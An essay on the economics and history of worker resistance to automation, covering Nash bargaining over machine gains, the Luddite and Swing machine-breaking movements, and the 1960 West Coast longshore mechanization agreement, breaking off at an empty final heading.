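# Worker resistance to automation, from the Luddites to AI contract clauses

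## How bargaining divides the gains from a new machine

Worker resistance to automation means whatever workers do, alone or through unions, to stop, slow or profit from machines that take over part of their work. The best-known episode, and one of the earliest, began in 1811, when English textile workers who called themselves Luddites smashed machines they blamed for low pay. Their name became a general word for anyone hostile to technology. Workers have always used other methods too. Twentieth-century dockworkers fought the shipping container and later accepted it in return for payment, and since 2023 screenwriters and other unionised workers have negotiated rules on artificial intelligence. In most of these disputes the machine raised output or cut costs, and much of the fighting was over who would get the gain.

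### Why higher output need not raise pay

Employers decide whether to hire, and at what wage, based on marginal productivity, which is what one more worker would add to output. Average productivity is total output divided by the number of workers. Acemoglu and Johnson (2024), in *Learning from Ricardo and Thompson*, argue that people confuse the two when they assume that workers share in the gain more or less automatically because employers can afford to pay productive people more. They call this common view the "productivity bandwagon."

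In a hypothetical weaving shed, ten people at ten handlooms each make 10 yards of cloth a day. An eleventh weaver with an eleventh loom would add another 10, so average and marginal output per worker are the same. The owner then installs machines that need only two minders and produce 200 yards a day. Average output per worker rises to 100 yards, but a third minder would add almost nothing. Although the owner could afford to pay the two minders ten times the old wage, he has little reason to when eight unemployed weavers could replace them.

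The two quantities often rise together. Acemoglu and Johnson say this can happen when the cheaper product sells so well that employers need more people for work machines cannot do, in the same trade or a neighbouring one, or when the technology creates new tasks. British cotton shows this happening and then ending. Spinning 100 pounds of cotton took over 50,000 hours of labour in the early 1700s and about 300 by 1795, and the cheap yarn gave handloom weavers about twenty very good years. After the power loom arrived, handloom weavers' weekly pay fell from 240 old pence in 1806 to 99 in 1820, while factory workers' pay barely moved, from 121 to 124.

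I doubt the power loom alone explains the fall in handloom weavers' pay. In 1813 Britain had about 2,400 power looms and some 212,000 handloom weavers, and because handloom weaving was easy to learn, people kept entering the trade even as pay fell. Acemoglu and Johnson argue that politics mattered too. Workers had no legal right to bargain collectively and hardly any of them could vote, and when workers have little bargaining power, firms keep most of the gains from a new technology.

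Pay is also different from the labour share, the part of an industry's or a country's income that goes to workers. Autor and Kausik (2026), in *Resolving the automation paradox*, report that the American labour share fell from 67.8% to 58.4% between 1987 and 2019. Average pay equals the labour share times output per worker, so it can still rise when the share falls if output per worker grows enough. They estimate that the falling share contributed about 16% of American real wage growth between 1954 and 2019. But their model assumes competitive markets, and they accept that wages would suffer if the share fell because firms had gained market power.

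*Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (2026) reaches a similar result for AI. In its model, AI always raises output per worker. Labour's share of income falls when firms can substitute AI for labour fairly easily (an elasticity of substitution above one). Wages fall only when the elasticity passes a higher threshold, which is outside the range of existing estimates. Workers can therefore gain from a machine while its owners gain much more.

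### The bargaining rule

In those competitive models, the market sets pay. But in a union dispute, the two sides need each other, at least for a while, and many different wages would leave both better off than no deal.

A side's fallback is its income while there is no agreement, such as strike pay and earnings from odd jobs for the workers, or sales from stock for the employer. Bargaining divides the surplus, which is what the two sides produce together minus the sum of their fallbacks. The bargaining weight is the fraction of the surplus that goes to the workers. Leverage is the loss one side can impose on the other by refusing to agree, relative to its own loss.

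The standard rule comes from the mathematician John Nash. Nash (1950), in *The Bargaining Problem*, named negotiation between an employer and a union as one of the situations he had in mind. He set out conditions that a reasonable settlement should meet. Among them: no other available deal should be better for both sides, two sides in identical positions should get identical gains, and removing options that nobody would have chosen should change nothing. Only one settlement passes, namely the one that makes the product of the two sides' gains over their fallbacks as large as possible. When the parties are dividing money, each gains the same amount. Later economists allowed unequal weights, which gives:

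pay = worker's fallback + bargaining weight × surplus

Suppose a worker produces 100 a day and has a fallback worth 40, the employer earns nothing during a strike, and the two sides have equal bargaining weights. The surplus is 100 − 40 − 0 = 60, and the worker gets the fallback plus half the surplus, so pay is 40 + 30 = 70. (The product of the two sides' gains, which Nash's solution maximizes, is 30 × 30 = 900 at a wage of 70, but only 20 × 40 = 800 at a wage of 60.) Now suppose a machine that still requires the worker raises output to 160, after the machine's own costs.

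| | Before the machine | With the machine |
|---|---|---|
| Output per worker-day | 100 | 160 |
| Worker's fallback | 40 | 40 |
| Employer's fallback | 0 | 0 |
| Surplus | 60 | 120 |
| Pay | 70 | 100 |
| Left for the employer | 30 | 60 |
| Labour share | 70% | 62.5% |

Pay rises by 43%, the employer's take doubles, and the labour share falls.

The employer cannot simply install the machine and go on paying 70, because at that wage a strike would cost the employer three times as much as it would cost the workers. The employer would lose the entire 90 it makes per worker-day, while each worker would lose only 30, the difference between 70 and the fallback of 40. At a wage of 100, a strike would cost each side 60, so their leverage would be equal. Workers have this leverage only if the employer still needs them to run the machine. An employer who can produce just as well without workers has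 no reason to pay them more than their fallback.

### What sets the fallback and the weight

Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein (1989) argue in *Noncooperative Models of Bargaining* that each side's fallback in a strike is what it receives while the strike lasts, rather than what the worker's next-best job would pay. A job elsewhere matters only if it pays more than bargaining would deliver. In the example, the job pays 70 before the machine arrives. An offer of 60 from another firm doesn't change that wage, because no worker would quit to take it, but an offer of 80 forces the employer to pay 80.

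In the simplest version of the Nash rule, the fallback is life on benefits, and each extra dollar of benefit should add 24 to 48 cents to pay. *Wages and the Value of Nonemployment*, by Jäger, Schoefer and colleagues, tested this with four Austrian reforms between 1976 and 2001 that raised unemployment benefits for some workers but not others. They found an increase of less than one cent and could rule out more than three. One explanation they consider promising is that the real threat in wage talks is to drag them out, which is close to treating the fallback as workers' income during a strike. I therefore expect better unemployment benefits to do little for pay through bargaining, and income that workers can draw during a dispute to do more. In the example, a strike fund that raises the fallback from 40 to 60 raises pay from 70 to 80.

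A side's bargaining weight comes largely from its patience. In *The Nash Bargaining Solution in Economic Modelling*, Binmore, Rubinstein and Wolinsky (1986) showed that when two sides take turns making offers, the outcome approaches Nash's as the pressure to settle becomes negligible. In models of this type, the side that minds delay less gets more. If the workers discount the future at twice the employer's rate, because rent is due and savings are low, their weight drops from one half to one third, and their pay before the machine is 60 instead of 70.

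Equal weights probably overstate most workers' bargaining power. Jäger and colleagues averaged studies of how pay responds when a firm becomes more productive, and put workers' weight at about 0.1. At that weight, the machine in the example raises pay only from 46 to 52. In *Who Profits from Patents*, Kline, Petkova and colleagues (2018) compared American firms whose patent applications initially succeeded with those whose applications initially failed. They found a higher share, with workers receiving roughly 30 cents of each extra dollar of surplus.

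NBER's *Employees See Wage Gains when Small Firms Win Patents* (2019), a summary of the same research, reports an above-average figure of 61 cents for employees who had been at the firm since the patent application and stayed on. The researchers suggest that the firm shares most with the people it would find most expensive to replace. These figures don't measure what a union can extract by threatening to close a port, where workers' bargaining weight may well be higher.

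Law can also shift the terms, most directly by deciding whether an employer may hire replacements during a strike. *The Effect of Collective Bargaining Legislation on Strikes and Wages* (Cramton, Gunderson and Tracy, 1999) examines large private-sector contracts in Canada from 1967 to 1993. Bans on replacement workers were associated with more and longer strikes and with significantly higher wage settlements, which cost employers an estimated average of 4.75 million Canadian dollars per contract. Only three provinces had such a ban, two of them for just the last months of the period, so the evidence comes mostly from Quebec.

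The Canadian Chamber of Commerce (2024), a business lobby, cites a 2010 study by Benjamin Dachis and Robert Hebdon that found instead that bans lower wages by discouraging investment. Both effects could be real. The bargaining rule treats the surplus as fixed, but an employer who expects half of a machine's return to go into wages may buy fewer machines. The Government of Canada's *Protecting Canadian Labour* (2025) nevertheless announced a ban for federally regulated workplaces, in force since June 2025.

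Some Canadian jurisdictions also let a union reopen its contract when the employer introduces new technology. The rationale is that if the union had to wait for the contract to expire, the machine might already be running and the union's bargaining power gone. Cramton and colleagues expected these laws to reduce strikes, but found strikes four to five percentage points more likely where the laws applied.

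### What the rule leaves out

Nash assumed that both parties are highly rational, equally skilled at bargaining and fully informed about each other's preferences. Parties with that much information should settle at once, without a strike. Cramton and colleagues argue that real strikes happen because the union does not know how well the employer is doing. An employer can always claim that business is bad, and enduring a costly strike is one way to prove it.

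The rule also applies only to two parties. Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein show that with three, almost any division can be a stable outcome if the parties are patient enough, which matters where several unions face one employer. The formula also leaves out the people who lose their jobs to the machine. If the machine lets five workers do the work of ten, pay for the five who stay may rise exactly as the rule predicts while the other five lose their jobs.

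Successful bargaining can make a job a target for automation. Acemoglu and Restrepo (2025), in *Automation and Rent Dissipation*, point out that an employer weighs the cost of a machine against the wage, so the jobs most worth automating are those that pay well above what the same people could earn elsewhere. They estimate that between 1980 and 2016 automation pushed American workers out of jobs that paid about 35% more than their alternatives. Much of this was wasteful, because the employer saves the whole wage while the economy gains only what the displaced worker goes on to produce. Acemoglu and Restrepo treat the extra pay as fixed, but a union that can renegotiate could give some of it up to keep the jobs.

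Finally, the rule describes how a surplus gets divided, not whether the division is fair. Binmore and colleagues say outright that their theory has little bearing on what a just agreement would be. In the first example, a worker with a fallback of 10 would get 55, while a worker with a fallback of 40 gets 70 for the same work. Few people would call that just, but it is a reasonably accurate description of how poverty weakens a bargainer. Nash's rule is also not the only candidate. *Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem* (Kalai and Smorodinsky, 1975) started from different conditions and derived a different rule, although the two agree in a simple division of money like the one above.

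### Six kinds of arrangement

The settlements that workers have sought or won over new machines fall into six kinds, and many contracts combine several.

- Stopping or delaying the machine, which preserves the old jobs for a time and postpones the gain.
- Reserving the new jobs for existing workers, so that the employer still needs them once the machine is running.
- A buyout, in which workers give up jobs or work rules (limits on how work is done, such as a minimum gang size) for money, pensions or a guaranteed job or income.
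- A royalty, a payment to workers or their fund for each unit the machine handles or reproduces.
- Notice and consultation, which oblige the employer to inform workers and hear them out before a change but usually leave the decision with management.
- Consent over the use of a person's own work or likeness, which lets a writer or performer refuse a use or charge for it.

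## Machine breaking in England, 1811 to 1832

English workers who had no vote, legal union or strike fund could still stop a machine by breaking it, and they did so on a large scale twice in twenty years. Textile workers began in 1811 under the name of Ned Ludd, and farm labourers followed in 1830 under the name of Captain Swing. The first Luddites smashed stocking frames, which had been invented about two hundred years earlier, so they fit poorly with both groups' reputation for hating machinery.

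### Three trades under one name

*'Engines of Mischief'* (Randall, 2006) retells the story of Ned Ludd, a stocking-maker's apprentice who flattened his machine with a hammer when he was told to "square his needles", meaning adjust the machine. Newspapers spread his name to other regions, where workers in different trades used it in their own disputes. *Writings of the Luddites* (Binfield, 2004) describes three movements.

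| Region | Workers | Machines attacked | Main demands |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nottinghamshire, Derbyshire and Leicestershire, from March 1811 | Framework knitters, who made stockings | Wide knitting frames, later some ordinary ones | Old piece rates; no "cut-up" stockings; no unapprenticed "colts" |
| West Riding of Yorkshire, from early 1812 | Croppers, who finished woollen cloth | Shearing frames and gig mills | Removal of the machines |
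| Lancashire and Cheshire, from early 1812 | Cotton weavers, with some spinners | Steam-powered looms | Removal of the looms; better pay; cheaper food |

Most Midlands knitters rented their frames by the week, usually from hosiers (the merchants who ran the stocking trade), and owed the rent even when they had no work. An ordinary frame made a stocking in one piece, while a wide frame made flat fabric that people with little training could cut up and sew into cheap stockings. These people included women and "colts", workers who had not served the legally required seven-year apprenticeship. Knitters had tolerated wide frames for years when the frames were used for pantaloons, but they objected when hosiers used them for stockings and the price of their own work fell.

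In February 1811, knitters in the village of Arnold first took the jack-wires out of the offending frames, which stopped the machines without ruining them. According to Griffin's *Luddism, Machine-Breaking and the Swing Riots*, they left the wires in local churches as security for the hosiers' good behaviour. The hosiers would not bargain, and on 11 March a crowd smashed between fifty and sixty-three frames at Arnold, depending on the account. Knitting Together's *Luddite frame breaking* puts the total number of frames broken by 1812 at more than eight hundred. The knitters attacked selectively. At Bulwell in November, after a defender shot one of them dead, they forced their way into a hosier's house, broke every wide frame and left the ordinary ones alone.

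Hobsbawm (1952) slightly overstated the case in *The machine breakers* when he concluded that the Midlands movement was not directed against new machinery at all. In November 1811 the Duke of Newcastle told the government that the wide frame let manufacturers hire women for work that men had done, and the Luddites later broke some ordinary frames because women were working them. The knitters were defending both a rate of pay and skilled men's hold on the trade, and a full victory would have shut out women and untrained workers.

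Yorkshire's croppers come closer to the popular image of the Luddites. They trimmed the raised surface of woollen cloth with hand shears weighing forty or fifty pounds, and the shearing frame did the same job but required less skill. In the spring of 1812 they attacked so often around Leeds that within a fortnight most frames outside the largest mills were wrecked or out of use, many because their owners had disabled them. The large mills were harder to attack, and at Rawfolds soldiers and mill workers drove the attackers off and killed two of them. A group led by the cropper George Mellor then murdered William Horsfall, who owned another mill, and were hanged in January 1813.

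In and around Manchester the steam looms stood in big factories, so breaking them took a big crowd, which Luddites often drew from food riots. Coal miners and carters joined in. It is hard to say what such a crowd was protesting against, because several troubles had come at once. The war with Napoleon had closed European markets, the United States had shut its ports to British ships in 1809, and the harvests of 1810 and 1811 were bad. Binfield thinks machines were simply easier to reach than the other causes of hardship.

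### What the law allowed

The Combination Acts prohibited collective bargaining until Parliament repealed them in 1824, as Navickas notes in *Luddism, Incendiarism, and the Defence of Rural 'Task-scapes' in 1812*. Nobody enforced the Acts against employers. Acemoglu and Johnson cite contemporary reports that factory owners had agreed not to hire workers who quit a neighbouring mill.

Many textile workers wanted the government to enforce old laws. The knitters pointed to a charter from Charles II that, as they read it, permitted only stockings made in one piece and allowed the destruction of frames that made "spurious articles". But according to *The Industrial Revolution*, an economic history, the House of Commons had set aside the by-laws of the knitters' chartered company in 1753. A bill to regulate their wages and apprentices failed in the 1770s, after which rioters destroyed some 300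 frames belonging to Samuel Need, a hosier who had given evidence against them. In the woollen trades, Parliament repealed the ban on hiring unapprenticed workers in 1809. A workers' petition with a reported 130,000-plus signatures also failed.

In early 1812 Parliament raised the maximum penalty for frame breaking from fourteen years' transportation (removal to a penal colony) to death. The government sent 12,000 troops against the Luddites, which Hobsbawm points out was a larger force than Wellington had taken to fight Napoleon's armies in Spain and Portugal in 1808. Civil officers and hosiers in Nottingham offered £2,000 in rewards for informers. Hobsbawm says that no one in Nottinghamshire denounced a Luddite, although many small masters must have known who had broken their frames.

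Some victims of machine breaking said they had not cut wages. The National Archives' *Why did the Luddites protest?* reproduces a reward poster from January 1812 on which the men who worked three broken frames certify that they had no reason to complain of their master. They may have meant it, but a man who rented his frame and depended on a hosier for work could not easily refuse to sign.

### Bargaining by riot

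Hobsbawm's essay is the classic defence of the machine breakers as rational people. He argued that wrecking was an ordinary way to put pressure on an employer in trades where a strike was hard to hold, and he called it "collective bargaining by riot". The knitters worked alone or in small groups in scores of villages. They had no strike fund, so somebody was always hungry enough to go on working. Breaking a frame solved both problems because nobody could then work it.

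His best evidence is an 1814 letter from the town clerk of Nottingham. Knitters were striking against J. and George Ray, a firm where most of the men owned their frames and could stop work. Most other firms owned the frames and controlled the knitters through them. The clerk thought breaking frames was perhaps the most effective weapon the men had against those firms.

Wrecking gave workers leverage because it cost the employer more than lost output. Go back to the worker who produces 100 a day, has a fallback of 40 and earns 70. Suppose rioters can also destroy property worth 20 for every worker-day that the dispute lasts. The employer's fallback drops to −20, the surplus rises from 60 to 80, and pay rises to 40 + 40 = 80. Now suppose that soldiers and hangings make rioting cost the workers 20 a day as well. Their own fallback falls to 20, the surplus is 100, and pay is 20 + 50 = 70, exactly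 where it started. The 1812 Act could therefore weaken the knitters without protecting a single frame. (Lawful strikes with funds behind them later put pressure on employers at much less risk to the workers' necks.)

Hobsbawm's list of victories comes mostly from the century before the Luddites. In 1726 and 1727 weavers in the west of England broke into employers' houses and slashed cloth in the looms, and Parliament approved an agreement that gave them most of what they wanted. Northumberland miners burned pithead machinery in the 1740s and won a sizeable wage rise. In 1765 they smashed machines again and won the freedom to change employers when their annual contracts ended. The threat of damage could also discourage wage cuts without a riot. In 1829 a leading colliery manager told a House of Lords committee that he did not think owners in the north-east could cut wages without risking the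 destruction of the mines.

Hobsbawm counted a dispute as a success if workers held rates steady against employers who were always trying to cut them. He says that disputes involving north-eastern miners, sailors and coal boatmen ended in victory or a tolerable compromise about half the time. He gives only examples for other trades, so his essay shows that rioting could work but not how often. Cloth workers in Wiltshire had something close to a union when they struck, burned and wrecked in 1802, and Griffin uses their case to correct Hobsbawm, who tied wrecking to trades where unions hardly existed.

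The victories also depended on the government staying neutral. In 1726 ministers dismissed talk of sedition and urged the two sides to settle. From the 1790s the Home Office supported the employers, and by 1812 it was sending an army.

### What the knitters won

The clearest concession came two weeks after workers broke the first frames. On 26 March 1811 Nottingham's hosiers met, condemned the attacks and recommended that the whole trade pay "the OLD PRICES" for stockings made in one piece. The promise appears to have held through the summer, Randall reports, but broke down as autumn turned to winter, so the knitters got their old rates back for about half a year.

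The recommendation was not binding, so any hosier who ignored it could pay less and undersell those who followed it. It also covered only one-piece stockings and did nothing about the cut-ups that were dragging prices down. Griffin says later agreements also failed because some employers never carried them out. London's silk weavers had stronger protection under the Spitalfields Acts, which let magistrates fix piece rates for the whole district. Hobsbawm notes that a surprising number of employers wanted to keep those Acts because they prevented unrest.

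Public talks between knitters and hosiers in December 1811 failed, and frame breaking continued into the spring. Binfield lists "some wage and usage concessions" among the reasons it stopped, along with spies, soldiers, cheaper food and the end of the government's trade restrictions. Nobody can say how much the concessions mattered. They did not settle the dispute, since frame breaking returned to the Midlands in 1814 and 1816. In 1845 Leicester knitters told an official inquiry that their wages had halved in thirty years. British History Online's *The City of Leicester* says that wages had more likely stood still while living standards fell. On either account, the knitters had kept no gains from the frame breaking of 1811.

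### The handloom weavers and Ricardo's change of mind

Cotton weavers lost far more than the knitters did. Their weekly pay fell from 240 pence in 1806 to 99 in 1820, while food cost as much as before or more. Acemoglu and Johnson cite a parliamentary inquiry of 1835 that measured weavers' earnings in food, using an average of flour, oatmeal, potatoes and meat. A week's income bought about 281 pounds of food around 1800 and 103 pounds by the early 1820s. Weavers petitioning for help had a motive to exaggerate, but witnesses with no sympathy for them gave similar accounts. In the good years a weaver could live on four days' work a week. By the 1830s many worked fourteen hours or more a day, six days a week, for much less.

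Hand weavers had few other places to work. In 1820 some 240,000 people wove cotton by hand, and the new weaving factories employed 11,000. Many weavers also hated the idea of factory discipline and took lower pay to avoid it.

The earlier mechanisation of spinning had not done this kind of harm. Lancashire workers rioted against spinning machinery in 1779 but then largely gave up, because a boom in handloom weaving gave displaced spinners work they could learn at home. The number of handloom weavers rose from 108,000 in 1788 to 184,000 in 1806. When the power loom mechanised weaving, the weavers had no other hand process to move into, since spinning was already mechanised and cheaper cloth created too little work elsewhere. Overcrowding in the trade had already caused some of the harm. Piece rates for muslin in Bolton began to fall soon after 1800, when almost nobody used a power loom.

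Breaking power looms did not stop their spread. In April 1826 rioters in Lancashire destroyed about 1,000 of them in three days, but the number in Britain rose from roughly 14,000 in 1820 to at least 100,000 by 1833.

David Ricardo, the leading economist of the day, changed his mind about machinery during this period. In 1817 he rejected the writer John Barton's argument that machines could reduce the demand for labour, and in 1819 he told the House of Commons that they did not. In 1821 he added a chapter, "On Machinery", to the third edition of his *Principles*, in which he said that his opinion had undergone "a considerable change" and that replacing people with machines was often very harmful to workers. That June he went further in a letter, writing that if machines could do everything workers did, there would be no demand for labour.

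Nobody knows exactly what persuaded Ricardo. Acemoglu and Johnson think events did, since he had already heard and rejected Barton's argument, and from 1819 he sat on a parliamentary committee that took evidence on poverty. This is a plausible guess based on the timing. They also mention a milder reading of the chapter, by the historian Joel Mokyr and colleagues, in which Ricardo still expected higher productivity to raise saving and eventually the demand for labour.

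Economic historians agree about the weavers but disagree about other workers, largely because they use different price indexes. Average real wages in Britain hardly rose before the mid or late 1820s according to the series that Robert Allen and Charles Feinstein prefer, but began rising in the 1810s according to Gregory Clark's. Estimates of total growth between 1770 and 1833 range from 8% to 40%, and even the highest is only about half a percent a year. Both camps accept that wages grew steadily from the middle or late 1830s. Before then, machines, a long war, bad harvests and a fast-growing population all held wages down. A weaver who was thirty in 1806 would have been about sixty by the time both camps agree that wages were rising.

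### The Swing riots

English farm labourers spent much of the winter threshing, or beating grain from its husks with a flail, and earned up to half of their winter income from it. A horse-powered threshing machine made each worker about five times as productive, and a water-powered one about ten times. In August 1830 a gang in the Elham Valley in Kent began destroying the machines, and by mid-October two people near Dover had received threatening letters signed "Swing". Magistrates then gave the first offenders only four days in gaol. Other labourers took the light sentences as a sign that the gang had been right, and the unrest spread across the south and east.

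In *Rage against the Machines* (2020), Caprettini and Voth count more than 3,000 incidents of unrest in 45 counties by 1832, including arson, looting and attacks on officials. Rioters attacked 514 threshing machines in the second half of 1830 alone. They also demanded higher wages and better poor relief, and some gangs asked farmers to pay them for breaking the machines.

Historians have long disagreed about how much machines contributed to the riots. Mokyr and colleagues argued in 2015 that the role of workers' fears about machinery had been greatly exaggerated. To test this, Caprettini and Voth searched 60 regional newspapers for advertisements that mentioned a machine, usually because a farm was for sale or to let, and added machines listed in official farming surveys. They then matched the machines to riots in 9,674 parishes. The chance of a riot was 26.1% in parishes where they found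 a machine and 13.6% where they found none.

A simple regression with controls links each extra machine to about 0.35 to 0.39 more riots, in a country where the average parish had 0.31. The trouble is that farmers chose whether to buy machines, and those who feared their labourers may have held back. So Caprettini and Voth looked for something that affected machine-buying but had no other bearing on riots, and settled on heavy clay soil. The reasoning runs as follows:

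1. Early machines could thresh wheat at a profit, but not other grains.
2. Heavy English clay was hard to grow wheat on, so parishes with more of it bought fewer machines.
3. If clay had no other effect on unrest, any shortage of riots on clay must come from the shortage of machines.

A parish with all clay soil had about 0.033 fewer recorded machines and about 0.214 fewer riots than one with no clay. Dividing the second number by the first gives roughly 6.5 riots per machine. This estimate assumes that clay affected riots only through its effect on the number of machines. Nobody can prove that assumption, but some reasonable checks support it. Clay parishes had similar population density, occupations and poor relief to other parishes, and they had not been more peaceful before 1830.

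Caprettini and Voth give two reasons why 6.5 is so much larger than 0.35. The frightened farmers make machines look less likely to provoke riots than they were, and the advertisements are an incomplete record of where machines were used. Rioters attacked threshing machines in 320 parishes, but only 36 of those parishes had ever had one advertised. Random gaps like these pull a simple estimate towards zero.

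The gaps in the records also inflate the larger figure. If only about one machine in nine was recorded, 6.5 riots per recorded machine means about 0.7 per actual machine. Even so, the implied total looks too high. The average parish had 0.062 recorded machines, which at 6.5 riots each implies 0.40 riots per parish, more than the 0.31 that took place. The margin of error (roughly 3 to 10 riots per machine) is wide enough to allow for this difference, but there is good reason to trust the direction of the result more than its size.

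The presence of machines explains where the riots broke out better than it explains when. Griffin notes that labourers in West Sussex attacked machines nearly forty years after the first one arrived there. A bad harvest, news of revolution in France and those four-day sentences all helped to start the riots in 1830.

In the half of parishes nearest to a manufacturing town, the link between machines and riots was a third as strong as in the remoter half. Caprettini and Voth take this to mean that labourers who could find work in a town left instead of rioting. The link was also stronger where landowners had enclosed more of the common land, where poor families had kept a cow or a few sheep. Both comparisons rest on the simple regression, because the soil method is too weak in the smaller samples, and Caprettini and Voth call the results suggestive.

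### Did the riots delay the machines?

Hobsbawm thought the farm labourers, the weakest of the machine breakers, had been the most successful. Their wage gains soon vanished, but the threshing machines did not come back on anything like the old scale. Griffin agrees, and finds that in many districts they were not in general use again until the start of the 1840s. Farmers who tried to replace broken machines risked having their barns burned.

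Caprettini and Voth have some statistical support for this. In a policy brief, *Rage against the machines* (2018), they report that farmers in riot areas afterwards avoided new machines of all kinds, and that people farther from the riots took out more patents, a pattern absent before 1830. The abstract of their working paper, *Rage Against the Machines*, says the slowdown in adoption and patenting lasted "for decades". Neither text gives a size for the effect, and the conclusions of the 2020 article do not mention it. A delay of about ten years for threshing machines is well supported, but the claim about decades of lost invention needs more evidence.

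Some farmers also helped the labourers by leaving their machines in the open for rioters to find. So many magistrates advised giving the machines up that Lord Melbourne issued a circular reminding them that the law protected machines like any other property. The radical journalist William Cobbett claimed in 1831 that threshing machines were unprofitable. With labour cheap and plentiful, a farmer might not have needed much persuading to give one up. Hobsbawm admits he cannot separate what the rioters achieved from what employers reluctant to use machines would have done without them.

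Fear of attack could be enough to stop machines for a while. In April 1812, many farmers near Wakefield took down their threshing machines after hearing rumours that the Yorkshire Luddites would turn on farms. Navickas draws this account from the diary of Matthew Tomlinson, a farmer who thought his neighbours were only encouraging trouble. He kept his own machine running, sat up one night with a loaded gun to guard his grain, and came to no harm.

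Elsewhere the delays were shorter. The Wiltshire riots of 1802 kept shearing frames out of most local mills for some years, but in an 1816 petition workers complained that the number of frames was growing daily. Somerset's rioters held off the spinning jenny from 1776 until the late 1780s. Rioters did not visibly delay the power loom, which by the mid-1820s could outproduce a hand weaver by more than seven to one. It seems that violence could delay the adoption of a machine that was only just worth buying, but did little to stop a very profitable one.

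The delay in mechanising threshing gave farm labourers back their winter work at the old low pay. Threshing by flail was men's work, so the women and boys farmers had hired to tend the machines lost their jobs. By 4 December 1830, labourers from West Chiltington in Sussex were already marching to the magistrates to complain that their parish had broken its promises. The courts sent 644 people to prison and 505 to the penal colonies, and hanged 19.

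## The West Coast docks and the 1960 mechanization agreement

Longshoremen, the dockworkers who load and unload ships, had more to bargain with than the Swing rioters, who could offer farmers little except peace. On the American Pacific coast, the International Longshoremen's and Warehousemen's Union (ILWU) had spent 25 years winning limits on how cargo was moved, which cost employers a great deal. In October 1960, the union gave up most of those limits in exchange for $29 million from the Pacific Maritime Association, which bargains for the coast's shipping and cargo-handling companies.

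### Break-bulk cargo and the union's work rules

Before containers, most manufactured goods travelled as break-bulk cargo, meaning separate boxes, bags and cartons. Longshoremen on the dock built these into a load, a winch driver lifted the load aboard in a sling, and "holdmen" inside the ship took it apart and stowed it by hand. To unload, they reversed the steps.

The union's power dated from a long strike in 1934. In *An Analysis of the West Coast Longshoring Productivity Trends*, Keesling (1979) cites a count of more than 20 major port strikes and about 1,300 local stoppages between 1934 and 1948. The men also won a limit of 2,100 pounds on each sling load, which the employers accepted in 1937.

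Gangs were also overstaffed. According to Carlsson's *Mechanization on the Waterfront*, a crew normally had eight men, although most jobs needed only two to four at a time. Under a custom called "four-on, four-off", half the crew drank coffee and played cards while the other half worked. Other rules made longshoremen handle the same goods twice. When a truck delivered cargo already stacked on a pallet, the pallet had to touch the dock, and longshoremen took the stack apart and rebuilt it before it went aboard.

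### Why Harry Bridges sold them

Harry Bridges, the union's president, was an Australian-born Marxist whom the federal government had tried three times to deport. He had resisted machines for years. But high handling costs were pushing coastal cargo onto trucks and trains, and Keesling says the union's leaders also feared that the government would impose worse terms if they kept refusing change. In a 1957 study, the union concluded that it could probably accept machines in return for strong protections for its members.

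The union also had few allies. The CIO, one of the two big American union federations, had expelled it in 1950 on charges of communist domination. In 1959 the president of the separate East Coast dockworkers' union rejected Bridges's proposal to bargain together. Lincoln Fairley, the ILWU's research director, took part in the negotiations and later wrote a book about them. In passages quoted by Air Freight News in *Can a book written about the 1960s negotiations offer a path...* (2023), Fairley argues that Bridges mainly wanted to preserve a strong union after years of political attacks. Waiting would also have been risky, because employers will pay to remove a work rule only while there is cargo for it to slow down.

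The two sides began with a trial in 1959. Employers put $1.5 million into a fund, and the union let them bring in labour-saving machines but not cut gang sizes. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Wage Chronology* (1977), the employers had talked since the early 1950s about sharing the gains from mechanization, but in May 1960 they offered to guarantee the men's wages instead, in return for a free hand. The two sides then argued over what the employers would get and how much they would pay. A fixed price would suit the employers if the savings were large, since they would keep everything above it.

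### What the employers bought

The Pacific Maritime Association's *Memorandum of Agreement on Mechanization and Modernization* (1960) let employers change methods of work, use labour-saving devices and stop hiring "unnecessary men". It also ended double handling. The old limit on sling loads still applied only where men built loads in the same way, and in the same numbers, as when the union had won the limit. Elsewhere, employers set the weight within "safe and practical limits".

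The agreement banned speed-up but defined it narrowly, as an "onerous workload on the individual worker". An increase in output from a machine, better organisation or the end of a work rule did not count.

The minimum gang for ordinary cargo was a winch driver (two on some ships), a hatch tender, two men to attach the slings and four holdmen, plus a gang boss in ports that used one. If the men had to move cargo by hand, the employer added two men for unloading or four for loading, so a gang loading by hand still had eight men in the hold. But the agreement ruled out four-on, four-off, so employers could expect all eight to work.

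Much of the employers' gain came from the rules on working during a dispute. Men had to keep working as the employer directed until the grievance procedure ended, and could stop only for a genuine health or safety problem. If the union objected to the number of men assigned to a new method, the employer's number applied until an arbitrator ruled. The union thus gave up the quick local stoppage, which had let it impose losses on employers with the least sacrifice by its own members.

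The agreement did keep one job protection. Employers did not have to have cargo sorted, stacked or moved on the dock, but if they chose to, only longshoremen could do the work.

### What the union got

Employers added $5 million a year to the fund for five and a half years:

$1.5 million + (5.5 × $5 million) = $29 million

The annual payment of $5 million was about 5% of the coast's longshore labour costs in 1960, which Keesling gives as $98 million. About $3 million was for retirement, death and similar benefits, and $2 million was for an income guarantee. If the money ran short, the benefits shrank in proportion and the employers owed nothing more.

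The guarantee promised pay for 35 hours a week, but only if hours fell because of changes made under the agreement. It explicitly excluded a drop in tonnage caused by a weak economy. In a recession, somebody would have had to decide whether the men had lost hours to mechanization or to the downturn.

Employers also promised not to lay off fully registered men because of higher productivity. If there were too many men, the surplus would retire early, voluntarily at first. The union and the employers could agree to make early retirement compulsory, with a higher pension. A man who retired after 25 years' service could collect a lump sum of $7,920.

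For each day of a forbidden stoppage, employers could withhold up to $13,650 from the fund. That came to about 85 cents for each of the roughly 16,000 registered men, while a day's labour cost the employer roughly $33 a man. The fine can't have deterred many people, since strikers already lost far more in wages each day.

### Who could draw on the fund

The benefits went to "present fully registered" longshoremen and clerks (the workers who check and count cargo), "minus attrition". Fully registered men were also called Class A men. Class B men, who were on probation, and anyone who registered later got nothing from the fund. "Minus attrition" meant that when a covered man died, quit or retired, the promise did not pass to anyone else and employers did not have to replace him.

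More than a third of the members who voted opposed the deal, and Carlsson says younger men were its sharpest critics. Eric Hoffer, a well-known writer who worked on the San Francisco docks, objected that one generation had no right to sell conditions it had inherited from another. This is a serious objection to any buyout. The men who collected the money had roughly five to twenty years left to work under the new rules, while the rules they gave up might have supported jobs for people still at school.

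### Where the savings went

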